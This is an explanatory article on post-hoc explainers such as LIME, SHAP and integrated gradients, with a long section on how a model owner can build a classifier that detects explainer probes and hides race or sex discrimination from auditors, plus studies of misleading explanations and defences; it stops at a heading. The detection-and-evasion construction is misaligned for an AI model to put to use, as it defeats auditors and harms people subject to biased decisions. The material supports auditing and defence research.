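# How LIME, SHAP and Other Post-Hoc Explainers Can Be Manipulated, and Why They Disagree

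## How LIME, SHAP and gradient methods explain one prediction

A post-hoc explainer is a method that reports which inputs drove a particular prediction of a trained machine-learning model. The two best known are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017). For a bank's credit model and one refused applicant, either method returns a number, usually called an attribution, for every feature of the application, such as debt, income or age. A positive attribution means that the feature raised the prediction, and a negative one means that it lowered the prediction.

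*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) reports that people have used these methods on models in law, medicine, finance and science. A main purpose is to detect discrimination in models whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, but the paper showed that a model that decides purely by race can pass that check. Explainers also often disagree about the same prediction. Both problems arise from how the methods calculate their numbers.

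### Models that need no explainer

A short list of rules or a decision tree with a handful of splits needs no explainer, because anyone can follow the calculation from the inputs to the output. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

A linear formula is simple in form, but no user can reasonably take it in if thousands of features contribute to the result, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the original LIME paper. Neural networks and random forests (which average the outputs of many trees) are even harder to understand. For these, an explainer builds a small model that approximates the large one, and the user reads the small model instead.

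The stand-in model can differ from the original. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the original model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so they require only that the stand-in behave like the model near the input being explained. This weaker requirement gives them a method that is model-agnostic, meaning that it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals.

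LIME's approximation can still be useful. In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism labeled 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this. But nobody had built that classifier to hide anything, so it was an easier case than an auditor may face.

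### LIME

For example, a toy credit model predicts the probability of rejection from two features, debt and income. The probability is 0.1 for an applicant with modest debt and a decent income, 0.5 if only the debt is high, 0.3 if only the income is low, and 0.9 if the debt is high and the income is low. An applicant in the last group wants to know why the model predicted 0.9.

LIME proceeds like this:

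1. It rewrites the input as a row of on/off switches. In a text each word gets a switch, and in an image each patch of similar pixels does. Here there is one switch for high debt and one for low income.
2. It makes altered copies of the input by leaving some switches on and turning the rest off. Chance decides both how many stay on and which. An altered input of this sort is a probe.
3. It runs the model on every probe and records the output.
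4. It gives each probe a weight that depends on how close the probe lies to the original input.
5. It fits a small linear formula to the weighted outputs. The coefficients of that formula are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

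where f is the model, g a candidate formula, z a probe and z′ its row of switches. The loss 𝓛 adds up the squared gaps between the model's outputs and the formula's. The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²) makes a gap count for less as the distance D between probe and input grows. The term Ω penalises complexity, and for linear formulas Ribeiro and colleagues simply forbid more than K non-zero coefficients. Their routine picks the K features with the lasso, a kind of regression that forces weak coefficients to zero, and then sets the weights by least squares.

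Numbers in a table have no natural "off" value, so the method creates its probes by changing them. Slack and colleagues reproduce this by adding random noise to every feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

LIME's users choose what counts as a part of the input, how to measure distance, the kernel width σ, the limit K and the number of probes. The number of probes depends partly on how long they are willing to wait. With 5,000 probes, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest in under three seconds on a laptop, while a prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

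LIME's attributions depend on the kernel width σ, even when the model, the applicant and the probes stay the same. Suppose LIME draws the four possible applications in the toy model equally often, and D² is the number of switches turned off. With a very large σ, all four get the same weight, and the fit gives 0.5 to debt and 0.3 to income. With σ at about 1.2, a probe with one switch off gets a weight of one half and the probe with both off gets a quarter, and the attributions become 0.53 and 0.33. As σ shrinks towards zero, they approach 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.0 although the rejection probability rose by only 0.8. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's settings heuristic, and it is hard to see why any one of these widths would be the correct one.

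LIME's explanation of the same prediction can also vary between runs, because each run draws different random probes. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation introduces sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

LIME also cannot express some reasons for a prediction. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of image patches cannot convey why, because the tone covers the whole image. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula will fit. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users a measure of how well the formula fits. That is sensible, but the measurement uses the probes, so a good score means only that the formula matches the model on those probes.

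### Shapley values

SHAP replaces the settings LIME leaves open with a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is present. His rule adds the members one at a time, credits each with the resulting rise in the total, and averages each member's credit over every possible order. SHAP explains a prediction by treating the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

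With two features there are only two orders, so the toy credit model takes a minute by hand:

| Order in which features appear | Debt adds | Income adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then income | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Income, then debt | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Debt gets 0.5 and income gets 0.3. They sum to 0.8, the difference between the applicant's prediction of 0.9 and the baseline prediction of 0.1. This property is called completeness.

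Debt alone adds 0.4 and income alone adds 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when an applicant has both, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them. The equal split is a convention about fairness, and neither half corresponds to anything inside the model.

For M features the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

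where F is the set of all features, S runs over every subset that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The bracket is what feature i adds on arriving after S. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i. With two features both fractions are 1/2, which gives the table.

Lundberg and Lee justify this rule by proving that, among all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, including LIME, only Shapley values satisfy three properties. The first, local accuracy, requires the attributions to add up to the model's output. The second requires a missing feature to get an attribution of zero. The third requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not decrease.

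*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses two small trees that score patients for a disease to show how an older method, due to Saabas, violates the last of these properties, consistency. The method credits each split with the change in the average output. Tree A splits on fever first and returns 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. For a patient with both symptoms, the average goes from 20 to 40 at the fever split and then to 80 at the cough split, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Tree B adds ten points for any cough and splits on cough first. The average now goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough matters more in tree B, yet its credit drops from 40 to 25. With Shapley values, its credit rises from 30 to 35, while fever's stays at 30.

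They also showed tree A to 34 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide up the 60 points by which the patient's risk exceeded the average. The most common answer was an even split. This is decent evidence that the Shapley rule matches human intuition about sharing credit, but it isn't evidence about faithfulness, because the volunteers were not looking at what a complicated model does.

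### Background data and KernelSHAP

The uniqueness proof takes v(S) as given, as did the toy example, which listed all four outputs. A real credit model has no output for an application with the income left blank, so somebody has to define what "income is missing" means. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, the proof does not determine that definition.

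Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features, written E[f(z) | z_S]. Because this is difficult to estimate, they suggest assuming that the features are independent of each other. The explainer then uses a sample of records, called the background data, to fill in missing features. To treat income as missing, it replaces the income with the value from each background record in turn, runs the model on each resulting record and averages the outputs. When every feature is missing, the average is the model's mean output over the background data, and attributions are measured relative to that mean. Some methods instead use a single reference input, which is a baseline in the strict sense. The choice of baseline or background data changes the attributions.

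SHAP is now called interventional when it fills the gaps with borrowed values regardless of whether they fit the known ones. Conditional SHAP instead uses only values that are plausible given the known ones, which requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another.

The other obstacle is the number of subsets. M features have 2^M subsets, so 50 features have more than a thousand trillion. Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021) give this as the reason for using an approximation in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, which describes Amazon's cloud service for explaining models. They chose KernelSHAP, from the 2017 SHAP paper, which is model-agnostic and works much like LIME. KernelSHAP samples masks, each of which marks some features as known and the rest as missing. It fills in the missing features from the background data, runs the model on the resulting inputs and fits a weighted linear formula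 to the averaged outputs.

What sets it apart is the weight. A mask z′ that keeps |z′| of the M features gets

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with this weight, and with every mask in the sample, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the masks that keep everything or nothing, so in practice the formula must match the model's output there. In the toy model, this fixes the constant at 0.1 and makes the two attributions sum to 0.8. The other two masks have equal weight and outputs of 0.5 and 0.3, and the best fit to them again attributes 0.5 to debt and 0.3 to income.

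This weighting is odd for a method presented as local. With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a mask that keeps only one feature the same weight as a mask that keeps nine and so produces a near-copy of the applicant. Both get 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. LIME's kernel would give very little weight to a probe with nine of its ten features replaced.

Each mask requires one run of the model for every background record, so 1,000 masks and 100 records require 100,000 runs for a single applicant. Users therefore have a reason to keep the background small. Slack and colleagues reduced theirs to ten cluster centres.

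### TreeSHAP

Explaining a model built from decision trees doesn't require this sampling. The 2018 paper with the fever example introduced TreeSHAP, which works directly on the trees. When a tree splits on a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that fits the applicant. When the split is on a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that went that way.

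Doing this separately for every subset would take time proportional to TL·2^M, for T trees with up to L leaves each. Lundberg and colleagues handle all the subsets in one descent by tracking the proportion of subsets of each size that reaches each leaf. The time then grows as TLD², where D is the depth of the trees. A model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain.

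A year later, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, compared TreeSHAP, which has no sampling noise, with model-agnostic methods. On their kidney-disease data, model-agnostic estimates with little sampling noise would have taken almost two days of processor time, or over three years with interactions between pairs of features included.

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values, but only for one particular definition of a "missing" feature. By default, the 2019 version bases this definition on the trees' branch counts, and an option treats the features as independent instead. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give different attributions whenever features are correlated. The default has the advantage of not probing the model, but it requires access to the trees, so an outside auditor who may only submit applications and look at the scores cannot run it.

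### Gradient methods

Anyone with full access to a neural network can compute its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the plain Gradient method to image classifiers, scoring each pixel by the size of that rate. This needs only one backward pass through the network. Gradient times Input multiplies the rate by the input's value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains that this gives a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

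Gradients can differ sharply between images that look identical to a person. To reduce this noise, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to many copies of the image and average their gradient maps. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

Gradients can also vanish where a feature matters most. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*: an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ (a black image, say) to the input x and accumulates the gradient on the way:

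$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, a property called completeness that Shapley values also have. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the attributions.

### Records that could not exist

Suppose the credit model also takes the applicant's age and years in the current job. The applicant is 22 and started work last year. One of the background records belongs to a 58-year-old who has been in the same job for 30 years. When KernelSHAP keeps the age and treats the job tenure as missing, it produces this:

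| | Age | Years in current job |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 22 | 1 |
| Background record | 58 | 30 |
| Probe | 22 | 30 |

The probe describes a person who started the job eight years before they were born. The model still returns a rejection probability for this person, and the explainer uses that probability in the applicant's explanation.

Such records appear wherever features depend on each other. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention children who are retired. In medical data, mixing can put systolic blood pressure below diastolic (*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, 2021). *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) warns that in surveys, where minors skip the questions about work, mixing can give a minor an adult's answers. LIME's noise causes a similar problem in tabular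 data, where adding a random decimal to a count of previous convictions gives a fractional or negative count.

Probes like these are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike the data the model is used on. Training makes a model's outputs good on real records but hardly constrains them elsewhere. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) observes that such combinations of values were absent from the training data and will probably never occur in an application. Explainers that mix or shuffle values nevertheless depend on the model's outputs for them. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) studies measures that shuffle one feature's values across the whole dataset, and finds that they put significant weight on these predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues count SHAP among the methods with the same flaw, though they add that, to their knowledge, nobody before them had systematically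 measured how badly the flaw affects SHAP.

In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues noted that Shapley-style mixtures of input and baseline might look very different from anything in the training data, and speculated that this could distort the attributions. Their own method, integrated gradients, can have the same problem, because it follows a straight line from a baseline to the input, and an all-zero baseline can be far from any real data. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) avoids the problem by building attributions only from actual records.

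Slack and colleagues made LIME-style probes from the records in COMPAS, a dataset on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. They then reduced the real records and probes together to two dimensions and plotted them. Even with so little detail left, the probes formed a clearly different pattern from the real records. A model can therefore learn to detect when an explainer is probing it, which is useful to anyone hoping to deceive the explainer.

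## Models that behave differently when an explainer probes them

In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed how the owner of a discriminatory model could get it past an auditor. They took models that decided purely by race or sex and made each one treat the explainer's probes differently from real records. LIME and SHAP then usually attributed the decisions to a feature unrelated to race or sex.

### The owner and the auditor

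In their scenario, a company has a biased model that it wants to use for decisions about bail, parole or credit. Customers and regulators must first be satisfied with the model. They can't look inside it, but they can submit inputs and read the outputs, which is all that LIME and KernelSHAP need. If the explanations rank race among the most important features, the customers and regulators will probably reject the model. So the company wants explanations that point to harmless features, without changing how the model treats real people.

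An owner who knows which queries come from an audit can deceive the auditor by simple means. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that auditors currently have to notify a platform before an audit. The platform can then switch to a more lenient model and switch back afterwards.

A probe-detecting model works even if its owner doesn't know who is sending the queries. The same model handles the auditor's queries and the public's applications, so an auditor who compared a saved copy with the deployed model a year later would find no difference.

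### A model with two branches

The construction is short enough to write in one line:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ comes from the real-world data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here e is the probe-detecting model, f is the biased model that the owner wants to use, and ψ is an innocuous model that ignores race and sex. The detector in e, an ordinary classifier, decides whether f or ψ handles each input. If it mistakes a probe for a real record, some of f's bias shows up in the explanation. It can also mistake a real record for a probe, in which case a real person gets ψ's decision instead of f's.

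Suppose a lender's model has a biased branch that refuses every woman and accepts every man, and an innocuous branch that ignores sex and refuses anyone whose loan instalments are high relative to their income. A 22-year-old woman with high instalments and one year in her job applies. The explainer's probes change her time in the job to 30 years, which is impossible at her age, as in the earlier example. The detector uses this to identify them as probes.

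| Input | Sex | Instalments | Years in job | Branch used | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Woman | Heavy | 1 | Biased | Refuse |
| Probe | Woman | Heavy | 30 | Innocuous | Refuse |
| Probe | Man | Heavy | 30 | Innocuous | Refuse |
| Probe | Woman | Light | 30 | Innocuous | Accept |
| Probe | Man | Light | 30 | Innocuous | Accept |

Across the four probes, the decision depends only on the instalments, so a linear formula fitted to these probes gives all the weight to instalments and none to sex. Only the applicant's own record went through the biased branch. LIME may fit its formula to thousands of probes, so this one record hardly affects the result.

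LIME's formula accurately describes the innocuous branch, and a measure of fit calculated on the probes would look excellent. But the model is designed to keep real applicants out of that branch. It refused the woman because she is a woman, while LIME's explanation attributes the refusal to her instalments.

### What happened on three datasets

Slack and colleagues tried this on three public datasets, each time testing on a tenth of the records that they had held back:

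- COMPAS is the Florida dataset from the previous section, and 51.4% of its defendants are African American. The biased model labeled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk.
- Communities and Crime covers 1,994 communities in the United States and asks whether violent crime is above the median. The sensitive feature is the white share of the population, which runs from under 3% to over 99%.
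- German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants, 69% of them men. The biased model decided by sex.

The innocuous branch based its predictions on a decoy, a harmless feature for the explainer to report instead of the sensitive one. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the decoy was an invented feature that had no correlation with race. For German Credit, it was an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income. Other versions used two invented decoys, and the innocuous branch predicted 1 only if exactly one of them was on.

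| Dataset | LIME, one decoy: decoy ranked first | SHAP, one decoy: sensitive feature displaced | SHAP, two decoys: sensitive feature displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested |

LIME almost completely failed to reveal the model's use of race. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME originally gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature zero, which was correct. After the change, it gave race zero and the decoy 0.42. When two decoys were used, they ranked first and second for nearly every defendant, and race ranked third about as often as any other feature.

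The SHAP results are weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. It states that the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature as important for any test case. But with two decoys on COMPAS, SHAP still ranked race first for a third of the defendants, which an auditor would almost certainly notice. With one decoy, it ranked race first for 16%. If an auditor explained the predictions for 20 randomly chosen defendants in that case, the chance that race ranked first for none of them would be about 3%. On Communities and Crime, SHAP never ranked the sensitive feature first when the attack used one decoy.

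The attack's success also depends on how accurately the detector identifies probes. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines missed probes and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. Against LIME, the attack became very effective once the score passed about 0.8. Against SHAP, it began to work at about 0.45 but improved gradually, and hiding the bias completely required a very accurate detector.

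Changing the explainer's settings didn't prevent the attack, even though LIME's attributions depend heavily on them. The attack worked equally well when the researchers changed LIME's kernel width or distance measure, and when they gave SHAP a somewhat larger or smaller set of background data. An all-zero background made SHAP's explanations even more misleading.

### Why completeness made SHAP harder to fool

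The researchers credit SHAP's partial resistance to completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to a total that depends on the model's prediction for the real applicant. That prediction comes from the biased branch. LIME has no such requirement, so its formula can be very inaccurate for the applicant's own record as long as it fits the probes.

Suppose another woman, with light instalments, applies to the same lender, and the model has ten features. The biased branch refuses her, so her prediction is 1, while the innocuous branch would have accepted her and returned 0. Half of the background records have heavy instalments, so if the detector catches everything except her own record, the average output with every feature missing is 0.5. Her attributions must therefore add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

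Left to itself, the innocuous branch would give her light instalments −0.5 and every other feature zero. That is 1.0 short of the required total. The missing 1.0 appears only at the very end, when the last missing feature is filled in and the probe turns into her real record. Each of the ten features comes last equally often, so the Shapley rule gives each of them 0.1:

| | Instalments | Sex | Each of the other eight |
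|---|---|---|---|
| Share from the innocuous branch | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal share of the missing 1.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Attribution | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Instalments still have the largest attribution, so a ranking by size would hide the bias. But the explanation is strange, because its largest attribution favours accepting a woman whom the model refused, and the reasons for refusing her are nine small, equal attributions. An auditor who checked the signs as well as the ranking might well question it.

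With two decoys, the −0.5 is split between them, so each gets −0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15, only slightly larger in size than the 0.1 for sex. Real detectors also send some probes to the biased branch, which adds to the attribution for sex, and a few of these are enough to push sex into first place. This fits the results, where the second decoy cut the success rate from 84% to 67% on COMPAS and from 100% to 71% on Communities and Crime.

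Lundberg and Lee wanted completeness for mathematical reasons, but it also gives some protection against fraud. That protection is limited because completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. When the two branches agree about an applicant, the decoy can account for the whole prediction, leaving nothing to spread among the other features.

### How much the demonstration proves

Huang and Hooker's *When AI Transparency Backfires* describes the same weakness in partial dependence plots as in LIME and SHAP. Insurers use these plots to show how predicted risk changes with a variable such as a driver's age. To draw one, the software puts each age in turn into every customer's record and averages the predictions. This creates some unrealistic records, such as very young drivers with decades of driving history. The researchers modified a claims model so that its plot looked neutral on age,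 while its predictions for actual policyholders stayed largely the same.

They also recommend comparing the model's actual outputs for different groups of real customers, a more direct check that needs no explainer. It would have exposed every biased model that Slack and colleagues built, because each was a one-line rule that gave one group all of the favourable predictions and the other group none.

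A real lender's model would more likely weigh dozens of features and add a moderate penalty for race. Comparing approval rates between groups is then less conclusive, because the rates can also differ for other reasons, such as income. Auditors want explainers to help them work out those reasons. The two-branch construction can use any biased model in principle. A moderate bias might be easier to hide because there is less of it, but the experiments did not test one.

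The versions built to deceive LIME made the same predictions as the original biased model on every held-out record. The versions built to deceive SHAP matched the original's predictions on only 91% of real cases for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime.

Those percentages probably overstate the detector's accuracy. If a decoy feature is effectively random, the innocuous branch will agree with the biased one about half the time by chance. A 25% disagreement rate would then mean that the detector sent about half of the real communities to the wrong branch. A bank that lent money this way to get clean explanations would be basing many of its decisions on an irrelevant feature.

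The owner also has to guess which explainer the auditor will use. Models built against LIME did not work against SHAP, and those built against SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor who ran both would have caught the models with the most impressive results. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, reran the COMPAS experiment and then tested combinations of the two explainers as a defence. The 2020 experiments do not show how well an owner could do by building a model against both explainers at once.

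The researchers got the 100% results for LIME with discretization switched off. This step normally sorts the numbers in a table into a few ranges before LIME explains anything, and most people who run LIME on a table leave it on. Discretization affects how LIME creates its probes, so detecting them might be harder or easier with the usual setting.

Despite these limits, the study shows that LIME and SHAP are not reliable tests of a model whose owner is uncooperative, because one working counterexample is enough and the study has several. If an auditor's only evidence is a LIME explanation that doesn't mention race, the model may still decide by race alone. The limits matter more for judging how likely such a fraud is, and how easily a careful auditor who also looked at real decisions would find it.

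### Other ways to alter an explanation

Researchers have found several other places to interfere:

- **The input.** Slack and colleagues cite work in which changes to an image that no person would notice could turn its saliency map, the picture of which pixels mattered, into almost anything.
- **The model's weights.** Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, point to earlier research on training models to conceal unfairness from several explanation methods at once.
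- **The background data.** According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, an owner who chooses which records an auditor receives can hide the influence of a sensitive feature.
- **The model's outputs.** Khan and Khan altered outputs so that SHAP gave the protected feature almost no attribution and, on one of two datasets, some common fairness measures also looked better.

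Counterfactual explanations have the same problem, even though they don't list attributions. They tell a rejected applicant what they would have had to change to be accepted. *SoK* describes models whose counterfactual explanations seem to require changes of about the same size from every group, although members of a favoured group can in fact be accepted with smaller changes.

These attacks differ in what the model's owner must control. Altering the background data fails if the auditor collects their own, and altering the outputs requires control over what the auditor receives. The owner of a probe-detecting model doesn't need to interfere while the auditor chooses the cases, runs the explainer and reads the results.

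### Whether people believe a misleading explanation

A false explanation does harm only if someone relies on it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether people do, using law students who all knew something about how judges decide on bail.

The researchers first asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use and which it should ignore. The students objected most clearly to race and gender, and they most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but left out the two facts the students most wanted. It was 83% accurate on held-out data.

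In the main part of the study, 41 of the students each saw, at random, either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender shown | Jail terms and missed court dates shown | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
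| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

All three explanations matched the model's predictions on 97% to 99% of held-out cases, so accuracy doesn't explain the differences. The students' written reasons were consistent with the numbers. Most were about whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed only correlations.

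The 41 people were divided into four groups, so each percentage comes from about ten answers, and 9.1% is one person in eleven. With groups this small, the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between roughly 10% and 70% or more is much harder to explain that way.

The study also used lists of if-then rules covering the whole model as its explanations, rather than LIME or SHAP output. One rule, for example, classified a defendant as risky if they had missed court before and had at least one earlier arrest. A student reading a bar chart of attributions might react differently. The absence of race from the chart would probably reassure some students, but this study didn't measure that.

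The deception also worked differently, and it is more worrying in one respect, because the bail model had no hidden branch and the misleading rules did predict its decisions. The rules could do this because other facts about a defendant, taken together, indicate a lot about race and gender.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model's predictions perfectly and still give the wrong reason for them. In their example, two features always have the same value. The model uses the forbidden feature and the explanation uses the permitted one, so their predictions agree on every real case. Someone choosing among several accurate explanations can therefore mislead people without changing the model.

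Six of the original 47 students did a different task, in which they could ask for further explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result makes sense because these students could ask about race directly instead of relying on explanations someone else had chosen.

### Has anyone done this in practice?

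There appears to be no public case of a deployed model that detects an explainer's probes. Huang and Hooker warn executives about manipulated plots but name no company caught manipulating one. The evidence for the attack comes from researchers who built the biased models themselves.

A real case would be hard to find, because a good probe-detecting model produces ordinary-looking explanations and outsiders seldom get to compare a company's explanations with its decisions about real people. The absence of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the practice is rare. Few companies may have needed such a model, since an owner who supplies the explanations can pick a flattering one.

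The closest real events concern what platforms showed to outsiders, and none involves an explainer. In the clearest example, staff at Meta worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam advertisements in its public Ad Library, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025). They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to Meta's internal documents, the aim was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

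Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads from the library, according to The Blaze. He has a point, because the staff also removed those ads from Meta's platforms, which benefited users. A model that detects probes gives real people no such benefit. But in both cases, someone worked out which queries an overseer was likely to make and cleaned up the answers to those specific queries.

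Other cases involve discrepancies that were not shown to be deliberate. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues mention a programme in which Meta shared data with researchers, who later found that the data were inconsistent. They also cite a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm that was criticised because the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues add in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, revised 2026) that results from TikTok's official data interface differed significantly from what its public interface showed during the 2024 European elections. They present this as evidence that the danger is "not theoretical". But a bug, a delay or a change to the product can also make an interface give different results, and an auditor can't tell from a mismatch alone what caused it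 or whether anyone meant to deceive. In each case, outsiders noticed the problem only because they could compare the official answers with something else.

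## Defences against manipulated explanations

A probe-detecting model must distinguish an explainer's probes from real records, so the most direct defence is to send probes that look like real records. Other defences involve looking for the change in the model's behaviour, combining explainers, or checking the model's decisions about real people. Several of these defences defeat the original 2020 attack, but researchers have rarely tested them against a model owner who prepared for them.

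### Probes that look like real records

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, replaced LIME's random noise and the values SHAP borrows from other records with the output of a data generator. The generator is a model that learns how features in the training data are related and produces new records with the same patterns. In housing data, for example, ordinary SHAP can create large houses with very low prices, while a good generator gives most large houses high prices.

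If probes followed exactly the same distribution as real records, no detector could tell them apart better than by guessing. The owner would then have to send both to the same branch. If the owner used the biased branch, the explanation would reveal the bias, and using the innocuous one would mean giving up the bias.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested three generators on the datasets and decoys from the original attack. They also let the owner train the detector on probes from the same generator, which makes their test much harder than most. The table shows how often each explainer ranked the sensitive feature first with one decoy and their most effective generator, which is built from random trees.

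| Explainer and dataset | Ordinary probes | Generated probes, owner unprepared | Generated probes, owner prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME, German Credit | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| SHAP, German Credit | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 18% | 24% | 0% |

The modified LIME did very well on two datasets and failed completely on the third, Communities and Crime. That dataset has 100 features, including population shares that must add up to 100%. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think the generator fails to capture such strict rules, while the detector learns them.

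For SHAP, the defence largely failed when the owner had prepared for it. SHAP keeps some of the applicant's own values and takes the rest from a generated record, so even two realistic records can combine into an unrealistic probe. LIME can avoid this problem by using each generated record whole. The researchers argue that a few explanations unaffected by the manipulation would be enough to arouse suspicion. That is reasonable for COMPAS, where SHAP still ranked race as the most important feature for a fifth of defendants, but the other two datasets had no such cases when the owner had prepared.

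A cautious owner can also defeat the modified LIME by using the biased branch less often. In a separate COMPAS run against a prepared owner, LIME ranked race first for 75% of defendants. When the owner restricted the biased branch to records that the detector rated at least 60% likely to be real, that figure fell to zero. But the biased branch then handled only 28% of real defendants, so the owner had given up most of the discrimination.

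They also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by averaging many small changes in the prediction instead of fitting a linear model. Without a generator, it ranked the sensitive feature first for 77% of COMPAS defendants and 67% of German Credit applicants, but for only 8% of communities. It is slow, needing roughly 8,000 to 45,000 samples on COMPAS, depending on the model.

The auditor needs suitable data to train a generator, and a poorly chosen generator can make things worse. The modified LIME also gave considerably different explanations from ordinary LIME for models with no hidden behaviour, though the modified SHAP barely differed from the original. The researchers released their versions as separate open-source code, and the standard LIME and SHAP packages still use their own sampling.

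*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) reviews several later attempts to create realistic probes. One of them, CLIME, needs an expert to write its constraints and works only on discrete data.

### Conditional SHAP

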